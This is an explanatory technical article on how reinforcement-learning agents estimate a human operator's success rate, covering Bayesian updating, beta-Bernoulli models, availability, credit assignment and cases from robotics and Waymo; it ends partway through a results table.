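# Estimating how reliable a human operator is in human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning

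## What an operator model is and why an agent needs one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying things out and receiving a numerical score for the results. In many practical uses, a person works alongside the program, ready to take the controls, answer a question or correct a mistake. People also make mistakes, some more than others, so a program that can call on a person needs some estimate of how likely that person is to get the job right.

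### Reinforcement learning with a person in the loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their 2018 textbook. The learner and decision-maker is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. A good policy collects the largest total reward over the long run, which can mean giving up reward now to get more later. Designers often give later rewards less weight using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

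The usual formal model of this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

Sutton and Barto's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the charge is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat while the robot is searching, somebody has to rescue it, and the reward is −3. People appear in this model only as part of the environment, and their rescue always restores the robot to a full battery.

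A human in the loop has a part in the decisions. The operator is the person who can step in, and the autonomous controller is the machine policy that does the task otherwise. The agent decides which of the two acts, and it learns from what happens. A request is when the agent hands control to the operator or asks for help, and a trial is a request with a recorded outcome.

The main reason to involve an operator is that trial and error on real hardware is slow. A robot that gets a reward only when it finishes a job may try for a very long time before it gets any. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined learning from reward with human demonstrations and corrections. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, their robot arms succeeded almost every time at tasks such as fitting a timing belt.

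### Three roles for the operator

In the first role the operator takes control and does the task. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020), a small wheeled robot had to drive through a partly closed door. Before each attempt the agent predicted how likely its own controller was to succeed from that starting position, then either used that controller or handed control to a person with a gamepad. It handed control to the person in 142 of 400 attempts.

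An operator can also answer a question and leave the work to the machine. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an example in a 2026 post on trustworthy agents. Claude is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it pauses and asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Anthropic distinguishes information a model can look up from matters of preference or intent, which only the user can settle. Claude's training rewards pausing over guessing in ambiguous cases, and Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. That figure does not measure how good the answers are.

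The operator's remaining role is teaching. In Luo and colleagues' system, the operator watches the robot arm and, when it goes wrong, takes over with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held device for steering in three dimensions. The system stores the operator's actions and uses them to update the policy. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger robot model on its own attempts, labels for success or failure, and corrections from expert operators. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

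An operator can teach an agent without using the controls. *CueLearner* (2025) covers advice about which action to take, good-or-bad scores, and relative feedback, which indicates how to improve an action without specifying the best one.

The roles overlap, because one handover can both finish a job and supply training data. They are still worth distinguishing, because an operator's error has different effects in each. A failed takeover spoils one attempt, while a wrong answer can mislead the agent for the rest of the task. A wrong correction enters the training data, where it may affect the policy long after the operator has left.

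### Operator models and success rates

An operator model is the agent's description of how an operator will perform. Its central quantity is the success rate, the probability that a given operator succeeds at a given kind of task under given conditions. A person who is excellent at steering a robot through a doorway may be poor at threading a belt, or poor at both after a long shift. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (2018) writes the machine's success rate as a function of the task alone, and the human's as a function of the task and the person's internal state. The supervisory system compares the two rates to decide whether to assign the task to the human or the machine.

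Some operator models contain much more than one number. In *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014), Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu represented the operator with an entire MDP, which gives a probability for every state change that could occur while the human is in control. One can use such a model to calculate the chance of reaching the goal from any starting point. They assumed that this model was available and suggested statistical learning as a way to get one.

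*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) splits its model of an operator who corrects a robot into two parts. One gives the probability that the operator steps in at a given moment, and the other describes what the operator then does. Two operators could make equally steady corrections but differ a lot in how soon they notice trouble.

### The assumption that the human always succeeds

The simplest operator model sets the human's success rate to 1. The can-collecting robot's rescuer is modelled this way, as are many other operators in the literature. Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, cite a 2020 self-driving car design that assumes the driver never errs and hands over control whenever safety is in doubt. A 2016 design allowed for a driver who was not paying attention at handover, but otherwise treated people as perfect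 drivers.

Designers have understandable reasons for assuming that human help always works. Costen and colleagues observe that much of the research aims to reduce human effort, and so treats the person as a resource to use sparingly. Designers then model human help as one more action, which is certain to lead to the desired state. This requires no data about people and always gives the planner a safe option to fall back on.

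Rigter and two colleagues fixed the operator's success probability at 1, with no uncertainty, "to simplify our experiments", and noted that their method could also estimate the human's performance. In one simulated task, they made the narrowest gap wide enough for a person to steer the robot through reliably, so the assumption was nearly true by design. They named fallible operators as future work, and all three co-wrote the later paper with Costen.

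The assumption does its harm when the autonomous controller is the better of the two. Take an autonomous controller that succeeds at a task with probability 0.6. Two people share the work of assisting it: operator A succeeds with probability 0.9 and operator B with probability 0.5. The agent has all three figures but does not know which operator is on duty. (Costen and colleagues used similar numbers for a drone taking photographs: 0.6 for the autonomous controller, and 0.9 or 0.3 for the human, depending on a hidden state, fatigue.) Leaving aside the cost of a request, the expected number of successes in 100 tasks depends on the agent's rule and on who is there:

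| Rule | A on duty | B on duty | Each on duty half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hand over | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Never hand over | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hand over only to A | 90 | 60 | 75 |

An agent that assumes a perfect human follows the first rule, "always hand over". This is the right choice when A is on duty, although the agent makes it for the wrong reason, and its designers may not notice a problem. When B is on duty, the agent loses ten successes in every hundred by handing work to an operator who performs worse than it does. The averages in the last column hide this loss because "always hand over" still scores well above "never hand over".

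Operator B is hypothetical, but there is now good evidence that real operators are imperfect even in robotics laboratories. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three tasks, and collected about 40,000 steps of human intervention. They trained a strong reference policy for each task and graded the humans' actions by its estimates of future reward. The corrections scored below the reference policy, and also below demonstrations that people had given from the start of a task. The sample is small, the grades are themselves learned estimates, and a low-scoring correction can still end in success. Part of the gap arose because the human and the robot were using different workable solutions, such as grasping from the left or from the right. Still, the researchers estimated that both succeeded roughly 70 to 80% of the time, well below 100%.

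Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that human consistency varied within a single task. Across 20 demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot, people's movements were much the same when picking up the knot but differed widely at the steps that required precision. This variation is a reason to trust the human less at those steps, though it is not the same as error. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, modelled the consistency of human corrections separately for each dimension of the robot's movement.

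A learning agent needs an operator model because reward can take too long to expose bad advice. When the operator is teaching, reward can eventually be enough. The method of Luo and colleagues stores the operator's corrections alongside the robot's own experience and uses reward to learn which to follow, so the finished policy can outperform its teacher. But this is slow. The algorithm of Zhao, Jin and colleagues, which imitates people closely where they are consistent and relies on reward where they are not, reached 90% success in at most half the time that Luo and colleagues' method needed. The need for a model is greater when the operator takes control, because the reward arrives too late to change who does the task.

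### Learning who is on duty

An agent that cannot see which operator is on duty can still learn something from outcomes. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the revised one is the posterior. Suppose that A and B work equally many shifts, so that the prior probability of A is 0.5. The agent makes one request, and the operator succeeds. Bayes' rule gives

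P(A | success) = P(success | A) × P(A) / P(success).

The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The bottom is the overall chance of a success, whichever operator is on duty, which is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The posterior probability of A is 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. If the operator had failed, it would be 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17. A failure moves the estimate much further than a success because A fails only one time in ten, while B fails half the time.

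The posterior matters because of what it implies for the next task. Before any trial, the agent's forecast for whoever is on duty is 0.70, which beats the autonomous controller's 0.6. After one success the forecast rises to 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.76. After one failure it drops to about 0.57, and the autonomous controller becomes the better choice. A single trial is enough to reverse the decision. (The tipping point is a probability of 0.25 that A is on duty, where the forecast equals 0.6 exactly.)

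After each trial, the posterior becomes the prior for the next. One success and one failure, in either order, leave the probability of A at about 0.26. The order does not matter as long as the same person stays on duty, their success rate stays constant, and one outcome does not affect the next.

The agent's current probabilities, here 0.26 for A and 0.74 for B, are its belief. An MDP in which part of the state is hidden is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and in principle an agent can handle one by choosing actions based on its belief. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that exact solutions in general require far too much computation, so practical systems approximate them. With two operators and two outcomes, the problem here is small enough to solve by hand.

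Costen and colleagues tested the idea on the computer game Angry Birds, in which players catapult birds at pigs. For each shot, the agent chose between an autonomous player and a simulated human, which was either a strong or a weak program and stayed the same throughout a game. The agent wasn't told which program it had. One version of the agent tracked how likely each program was and updated this estimate after every shot. The other used a single model that blended the two programs. The first version hit more pigs when the strong program played in a quarter, half or three quarters of the games. The two versions did about equally well when nearly all the games had the same program, because there was almost nothing to learn about which one was playing.

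A poor prior did little harm either. An agent that started every game at 50:50 performed about as well as one that started from the true proportions, even though it had only five shots to learn from. But the agent had a considerable advantage, because the researchers had built its models from 150 recorded games by each player at a known level of skill. An agent that meets a new operator has no such record and has to estimate figures like 0.9 and 0.5.

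## Defining success and deciding whose success it was

Success rates such as 0.9 and 0.5 are the number of successes divided by the number of trials. The designer of the agent first has to decide what a trial is, when it ends and what counts as a success. The same operator can have very different success rates depending on these decisions.

### When a trial ends

On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without crashing.

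This trial is a failure if it ends with the answer, but a success if it ends when the car is clear of the bus and success means no collision. Collisions are so rare that nearly every assistant, good or bad, would have a success rate close to 1 under the second definition. Ending the trial early keeps luck out of the result but can miss what happens next.

In *HARPS*, Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) found cases where a wrong answer helped. In their experiment, 36 people helped a simulated drone catch a moving target by sketching areas on a map and answering the drone's questions. One participant said the target was in an area where it wasn't. This drew the drone in roughly the right direction, and the drone's follow-up questions led to a capture. Another participant lied to get the drone away from a town it kept returning to, and that worked too. An agent can record both whether the answer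 was right and whether the task succeeded, then use whichever suits the decision.

A takeover also needs an end point, usually the completion of the task, a time limit, or the moment when the operator returns control. The last option leaves open how to judge the operator if they hand back a half-finished task and the autonomous controller then fails to complete it.

### Grades, misses and false alarms

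A binary outcome is easy to count but loses information. Burks and colleagues scored each participant's statements in two ways. The cruder score gave full marks to any statement that had some chance of being true. The graded score was the probability that the target was in the place described, divided by the highest probability that such a statement could have had. The graded score predicted performance better. People with lower graded scores took longer on average to catch the target, but the score accounted for only about 11% of the variation in capture times.

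Grading can also account for how hard an answer was to get right. In the simulations in *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization* (2023), operators circled a target's position on a screen. A correct small circle raised the estimate of an operator's reliability more than a correct large one, because a large circle is easier to draw around the target.

For yes-or-no questions, the two kinds of error need separate counts. Suppose that two remote assistants, C and D, each answer 100 questions about school buses, and that the signals are active in 20 of the cases:

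| Assistant | Active buses recognised (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12 | 2 | 90 |
| D | 18 | 8 | 90 |

C and D are both right 90% of the time, but C waves the car past eight loading buses and D waves it past two. Counting only the buses recognised would also be unfair, because an assistant who always answered "yes" would get a perfect score.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates a person's ability to tell two situations apart from their readiness to say "yes". Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to people who check an AI's work. (They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of this skill, but the formulas are standard.) With H for the share of real cases recognised and FA for the share of false alarms, sensitivity is

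d′ = z(H) − z(FA),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. C's sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.96 = 2.21, and D's is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. So D is better at telling the cases apart as well as readier to say "yes". If someone has recognised all of a handful of buses, z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number recognised and one to the total.

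How readily an assistant should say "yes" depends on how common active buses are and how much each kind of error matters. Here inactive cases outnumber active ones by four to one. If getting an active case right matters 100 times as much as getting an inactive one right, the best threshold for the likelihood ratio is 4 × 1/100 = 0.04. The assistant should then answer "yes" unless the evidence is more than 25 times as likely without an active bus as with one.

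### Availability and accuracy

Operators leave some requests unanswered. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests to one operator, who answers 35 of them, 28 correctly. The operator's availability, the probability of responding, is 35/50 = 0.7. Accuracy, the probability that a response is right, is 28/35 = 0.8. The probability that a request gets a correct answer is the product of the two, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which equals 28/50.

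An agent that stored only the 0.56 could not distinguish this operator from one who answers all 50 requests and gets 22 wrong. An agent can detect silence, however, and if there is still time it can then use the autonomous controller, which has a success rate of 0.6. Assuming that a correct answer leads to success and a wrong one to failure, asking the first operator gives an overall chance of success of 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. Asking the operator who always answers gives only 0.56, which is worse than not asking.

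Human operators can become much less available without becoming less accurate. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reported that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services during the disruption, one of which delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. There were too many requests for the assistants to handle, although they were no worse than before at recognising a dark traffic light.

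Because operators may answer late, the designer has to set a deadline, after which the agent records that the operator did not answer. A longer deadline makes operators look more available but keeps the car waiting longer at the junction.

The interface matters too. Participants in Burks and colleagues' experiment answered 57% of the drone's questions on average, and some said it was hard to notice when the drone had asked one. How often they answered had no clear relation to how quickly they caught the target. One person answered 31% of the questions and caught the target in 188 seconds, while another answered 80% and took 168 seconds.

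### A lost robot in an office building

The drone's planner used fixed values for availability and accuracy. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) had already proposed a way to learn both while the robot is operating. Its robot drives around an office building and sometimes loses track of where it is. The people in the offices can tell it its location, but they don't tell it where to go. The robot can ask only the person whose office it has reached.

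The person at each location s has an availability αₛ and an accuracy ηₛ, defined as in the example of the 50 requests. A wrong answer still counts towards availability, while silence and timeouts count as no answer. The robot receives a small penalty for interrupting someone who answers, but none if the request goes unanswered. Rosenthal and colleagues use these quantities in a POMDP so that the robot can weigh a short route against one with more help along the way.

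They also assumed that asking the same person twice would produce the same response. Under this assumption, people differ from noisy sensors, whose errors tend to average out over repeated readings. Asking one person the same question five times in one situation therefore counts as a single trial, and an agent that counted it as five would be overconfident in its estimate.

The robot starts with guesses for availability and accuracy, and makes a plan based on them. At each step it either follows the plan or takes a random action to explore. After a request it has to update somebody's record, but because it is lost, it may not know whose. The algorithm therefore divides each request among the possible locations according to the robot's belief. If b(s) is the probability of being at location s, and t counts the observations so far, an answer changes the estimate of availability to

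(1 − b(s)/t) × old estimate + b(s)/t.

After a silence, the update leaves out the final term. A robot that is 75% sure it is outside one office and 25% sure it is outside another counts three quarters of a silence against the first person and one quarter against the second. An answer naming a location raises the accuracy estimate for the person there and lowers it for everyone else, also in proportion to the robot's belief about where it is.

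Making a new plan takes a lot of computation, so the robot does it only when the results have moved clearly away from the figures behind the current plan. It checks this with Pearson's chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with the expected ones. For n requests,

χ² = (answers − nα)² / nα + (silences − n(1 − α))² / n(1 − α).

The robot replans when χ² exceeds 3.84, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if α were right. Suppose the plan assumes an availability of 0.8. After 50 requests, the expected counts are 40 answers and 10 silences. If the robot has received 35 answers, χ² is 3.13 and it keeps the plan. If it has received 34, χ² is 4.50 and it makes a new one. The 5% applies to a single check, so a robot that checks after every request will replan by chance more often, which wastes some computation but does no other harm.

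Rosenthal and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small simulated problem with two people and two destinations, one worth +10 and the other −10. The people's true availabilities were 0.7 and 0.4, and the robot initially assumed both were 0. Over 5,000 runs, its estimates reached 0.67 and 0.41. The robot typically replanned 20 to 30 times, while earlier methods had needed thousands of recalculations or more on problems of similar size.

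A version that always followed its current plan learned very slowly, because its first plan did not include asking anyone. Yet it earned an average reward of 4.74 per run, compared with 3.02 for the algorithm that also explored and 5.58 for a robot that knew the true figures from the start. Rosenthal and colleagues preferred their algorithm because the version without exploration earned very little when it began with the path where help was scarcer. Still, their averages show that better estimates of people do not always raise reward enough to offset the effort of getting them.

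This is early work, and all the learning took place in simulation, including in a larger test that used real data on who was available in 78 offices. In that test, the planner chose a longer route past people who were more likely to be in their offices.

The researchers also pointed out a flaw in the algorithm. If one person always answers and another never does, a robot that is unsure of its location will attribute some of the second person's silences to the first. Suppose the robot makes 100 requests, each time 75% sure that it is outside the office of the person who always answers. It is there 75 times and gets 75 answers. Assume the robot learns its location from each answer, so it credits the right person. The other 25 requests get no answer, and the robot attributes three quarters of each silence, 18.75 in total, to the reliable person. It therefore estimates their availability as 75/93.75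 = 0.8, when the true figure is 1, and more requests of the same kind would not correct the estimate.

The robot could do better by treating silence as evidence about which office it is in. Someone who usually answers is unlikely to stay silent, so Bayes' rule would attribute most of each silence to the person in the other office. With current estimates of 0.8 and 0, the reliable person's share of each silence falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and further updates reduce it again.

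### Credit between the operator and the controller

An agent that knows exactly whom it asked can still credit the wrong party for the result, because the operator and the autonomous controller both affect it. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. The robot's latest action was usually no worse than at other times, so the problem had developed over several steps. Operators therefore often take over when failure is already likely.

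Suppose that operator A succeeds 90% of the time from a fresh start, but only 50% of the time once the robot has jammed a part. The autonomous controller succeeds 60% of the time from a fresh start and 10% of the time after a jam. Out of 100 handovers to A, 80 come after a jam:

| State at handover | Handovers to A | A's successes | Successes expected from the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | 20 | 18 | 12 |
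| Part jammed | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 20 |

Operator A's overall success rate is 0.58, or 58 successes in 100 handovers. An agent that compares this with the controller's usual 0.6 will rate A slightly worse and stop handing over control. But the controller would have succeeded only 20 times from the same starting points, so A added 38 successes.

The comparison in the last column is counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened if someone else had acted. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same idea to define responsibility, and also considers what each party was capable of doing. The calculation gets harder when control passes back and forth. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) gives the example of a clinician and an AI assistant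 who treat a patient over time. A different decision by one would change both the patient's condition and the other's later decisions, and the method separates these two effects. It needs a causal model of the whole process, whereas the table needs only success rates from comparable starting points.

Operators can also get credit for the machine's work. Someone who approves everything the controller proposes will succeed 60% of the time without contributing anything. Peh and colleagues call this rate the "AI floor". In their model, a person either does the human part of the task, with probability F, or falls back on the machine. With a floor of 0.6, the joint success rate is 0.6 + 0.4F, so if a team succeeds 80% of the time, its operator contributes in only half the cases. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. The model cannot describe operator B, who takes over and succeeds only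 50% of the time, because the formula never gives a result below the floor.

When the operator is teaching, misplaced credit can train the robot to repeat its mistakes. Teegavarapu and colleagues gave their robot a bonus for actions the human took. Reinforcement learning normally passes value back to earlier steps, so the bonus could also reward the errors that had made the human step in. To prevent this, they kept two estimates of value, one with the bonus and one without, and used only the second to value future states. Without this separation, performance fell as the bonus grew. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) instead labels the steps just before a takeover and gives them less weight in training.

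Sometimes the handover itself causes a failure. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at takeover can make a robot's hand jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. Such a failure may be weak evidence of either the operator's skill or the controller's.

Responsibility for the Austin incident is also hard to assign. The assistant's answer was wrong, but the car had stopped by itself and then drove on while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its report in March 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that the US road safety regulator had opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

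### What to record

Errors in assigning credit show up in the data. If an operator's success rate drops just after a software update to the controller, the update probably changed the situations handed to the operator. Failures concentrated in the first seconds after takeover suggest late or clumsy handovers. If availability falls for every operator in the same hour, workload is probably the cause. If two operators' estimates drift together, each may be getting credit for the other's results.

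To check these explanations, the agent has to record several facts about each trial, most importantly the state at handover, ideally with an estimate of the controller's chance of success from there. It also needs the operator's identity, the type of task, and the times of the request, the response and the return of control. A log of who was acting at each step lets the agent separate the operator's work from the machine's, and *Training in Deployment* (2026) organises a robot's training data in this way. Recording what the operator could see also helps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as signal detection and distinguishes whether the relevant cues were visible in time from whether the person noticed them. If the assistant in Michigan had a poor view of the bus, a better camera might help more than a different assistant.

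These facts are safer to store than a reviewer's verdict on who was to blame. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants judged crashes of cars with a main driver and a second driver who could step in. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the car's makers less than when no human was involved. An agent trained on such verdicts would tend to underestimate its human operators.

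## Estimating one operator's success rate from outcomes

An operator who succeeds in 8 of 10 trials has the same observed success rate as one who succeeds in 80 of 100, but the longer record is much better evidence of the operator's true rate. To account for this, the agent needs a belief about the true rate, meaning a probability for each value the rate might have, which a simple statistical model can provide.

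### The beta-Bernoulli model

A Bernoulli trial has two possible outcomes, here success with probability p and failure with probability 1 − p. The agent does not know p. It can describe its belief with a beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The density at p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible. Raising a shifts the belief towards 1, raising b shifts it towards 0, and raising both makes it narrower.

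Suppose the agent starts with the prior Beta(a, b) and sees s successes and f failures. The probability of that record is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, and the exponents add up to give another beta distribution, Beta(a + s, b + f). So the agent only has to add 1 to a after each success and 1 to b after each failure. With the updated values of a and b,

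mean = a / (a + b)

standard deviation = √(ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1))).

The mean is also the probability that the next trial will succeed.

With a Beta(1, 1) prior, 8 successes in 10 trials give a Beta(9, 3) posterior, which has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. 80 successes in 100 trials give Beta(81, 21), which has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Both means are below 0.8 because the prior acts like one extra success and one extra failure.

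As before, the success rate must stay constant and the trials must be independent. Ten handovers during one afternoon of network trouble are weaker evidence than ten spread over a month, but the formula gives both sets the same weight.

### How many trials are enough

For a 95% margin of error m around a success rate p, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

If the rate is 0.8, estimating it to within a margin of 0.1 takes about 62 trials, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 246. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. A margin of 0.1 takes 35 trials if the rate is 0.9 and 97 if it is 0.5. A designer who has no estimate of the rate can plan for 0.5, which requires the most trials.

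An agent often needs much less precision than this, because it only has to know whether the operator is better than the autonomous controller. Suppose again that the controller succeeds 60% of the time, and that operator A has succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the probability that A's true rate is below 0.6 is 3%. Operator B takes longer to judge because B's success rate is closer to the controller's. The probability that B is better than the controller is 25% after 5 successes in 10 trials, and about 2% after 50 in 100.

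The formula for n breaks down for an operator who has not yet failed, because the observed p(1 − p) is zero. After n successes in a row, the rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of such a run is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is roughly 3/n. Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 10%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, restricts the rule to samples larger than 30. With 10 trials, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

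The upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) showed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the mean of a beta posterior gave 5.3%. The supposedly cautious limit made the disorder look less likely than it was. An agent that deliberately underestimates its operators can make a similar mistake, because it gives more work to the autonomous controller, which increases the risk of failure if the controller is less reliable than they are.

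### Choosing the prior

A Beta(a, b) prior is equivalent to a + b imaginary trials, a of them successful. The two imaginary trials of a Beta(1, 1) prior hardly matter after 100 real trials, but they can matter a lot after 10, especially if the operator has never failed. Winkler and colleagues compared three priors that statisticians use when they want to assume as little as possible. For an operator with 10 successes in 10 trials, Beta(1, 1) gives an 8.3% chance of failure on the next trial, Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 4.5% and Beta(0, 0) gives zero.

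They recommend using whatever is already known. In one example, a new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old one caused them in 0.15% of cases. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, given the same weight as data from 28 patients, leads to an estimate of 0.022%. For a new operator, the equivalent knowledge is the record of earlier operators.

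The prior also affects whether the agent collects any data. Beta(1, 1) has a mean of 0.5, so an agent that simply compares that mean with the controller's 0.6 will never ask the operator and never find out that the operator is A. A prior with a high mean and little weight avoids the problem. Rigter and colleagues gave their autonomous controllers a prior with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.35, which carries only as much weight as 0.3 of a trial. One success would raise the estimate to 0.95, and one failure would cut it to 0.19.

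If a prior with a high mean and a lot of weight is wrong, the agent can take many trials to correct it. Suppose the agent starts with Beta(99, 1), which has a mean of 0.99, and operator B is on duty. If B succeeds in half the trials, the estimate takes 390 trials to fall to 0.6, the controller's success rate. By then the agent has had about 39 fewer successes than it would have had with the controller. With Beta(9, 1), the estimate takes 30 trials to fall to 0.6, and the agent loses about 3 successes.

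Observed failures cannot correct a prior that puts all its probability on a success rate of 1. Such a prior gives failure a probability of zero, so when a failure happens, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. In practice, a system built on this assumption leaves the operator's rate at 1, well above the roughly 50 to 70% that Teegavarapu and colleagues gave a simulated supervisor to match their experiments with real people.

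Some designers still assume that a person who agrees to help will succeed. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that negotiates with a person over who does which step of a task. The robot estimates from the conversation how likely the person is to agree to help, and divides the expected human effort by that probability, so the effort counts double for someone who agrees half the time. Assuming that the person will then succeed may be fair for putting a box on a table, but it leaves the planner unable to detect someone who is willing but bad at the job.

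### Letting the rate depend on the situation

If there are only a few kinds of task, the agent can keep a separate beta distribution for each. This doesn't work when the state consists of continuous measurements, such as 30 depth readings from a robot's sensor, because the same state almost never occurs twice.

Goetschalckx, Poupart and Hoey (2011), in *Continuous Correlated Beta Processes*, proposed letting each outcome count partly towards similar situations. A function known as a kernel, K(s, s′), gives the share of a trial in state s that counts towards state s′. It is 1 for identical states and close to 0 for very different ones. The belief about state s is then a beta distribution with

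a(s) = a₀ + the sum of K(sᵢ, s) over the successes

b(s) = b₀ + the sum of K(sᵢ, s) over the failures,

where a₀ and b₀ come from the prior and sᵢ is the state in trial i. Rigter and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel

K(s, s′) = exp(−‖s − s′‖² / l),

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and l is the length scale, which sets how quickly the share falls with distance.

Suppose an operator steers robots through gaps, and the agent must estimate the operator's success rate for a gap of 80 cm. The operator has succeeded at 80 cm and at 85 cm, and failed at 70 cm. With l = 50, these trials have weights of 1, 0.61 and 0.14. Starting from Beta(1, 1), a is 2.61 and b is 1.14, so the estimate is 0.70. Counting all three trials in full would give 0.60.

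The method does not require harder tasks to have lower success rates. Goetschalckx and colleagues had in mind stroke patients who push a handle against adjustable resistance. Different resistances may involve different nerve pathways, so a patient's success rate may not fall steadily as resistance rises.

Goetschalckx and colleagues acknowledge that sharing outcomes in this way does not follow Bayes' rule, but argue that the main alternatives, which derive the probabilities from a Gaussian process (a distribution over smooth functions), also need approximations. On simulated data, their method was about as accurate as one of these alternatives and much faster. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the alternative's grows with the cube of that number. *Efficient learning of smooth probability functions from Bernoulli tests with guarantees* (2018) later introduced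 a kernel for which the estimates provably converge to the true success rates.

### The experiments of Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes

Rigter and colleagues used this process to predict whether each autonomous controller would succeed from a given starting state. One controller was learning from human demonstrations and reward, so its old results soon went out of date. For this controller, the agent used only outcomes from the most recent 50 attempts at the task. If a person had done most of those attempts, the agent had few outcomes to use and its uncertainty grew.

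The agent treated every state in an attempt as a separate trial with that attempt's final outcome. This gave it information about states in the middle of a task, but one attempt could count as many trials for a nearby state, so the resulting standard deviation was likely too small.

The experiments had three settings. In the first, a simulated robot arm had to push blocks of different lengths across a table without letting them fall off. In the second, a robot 62 cm wide had to drive through gaps that averaged 83 cm. The third used the real robot and the partly closed door, which the experimenters set to one of eight positions. To represent the person's time, each human demonstration had a cost of 1 and each failure a cost of 5. The agent chose the controller with the lowest expected cost, using somewhat optimistic estimates for controllers it had little data on.

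The table shows the total human cost. The simulation results are averages over 15 runs, while the real robot did one run with each of two methods. Where Rigter and colleagues tried several settings of a rival method, the table shows that method's best result.

| Method | Block pushing (1,200 attempts) | Simulated driving (400) | Real driving (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict success, then choose the human or the learned controller | 820 | 366 | 442 |
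| The same, with a ready-made controller as a third option | 746 | 433 | – |
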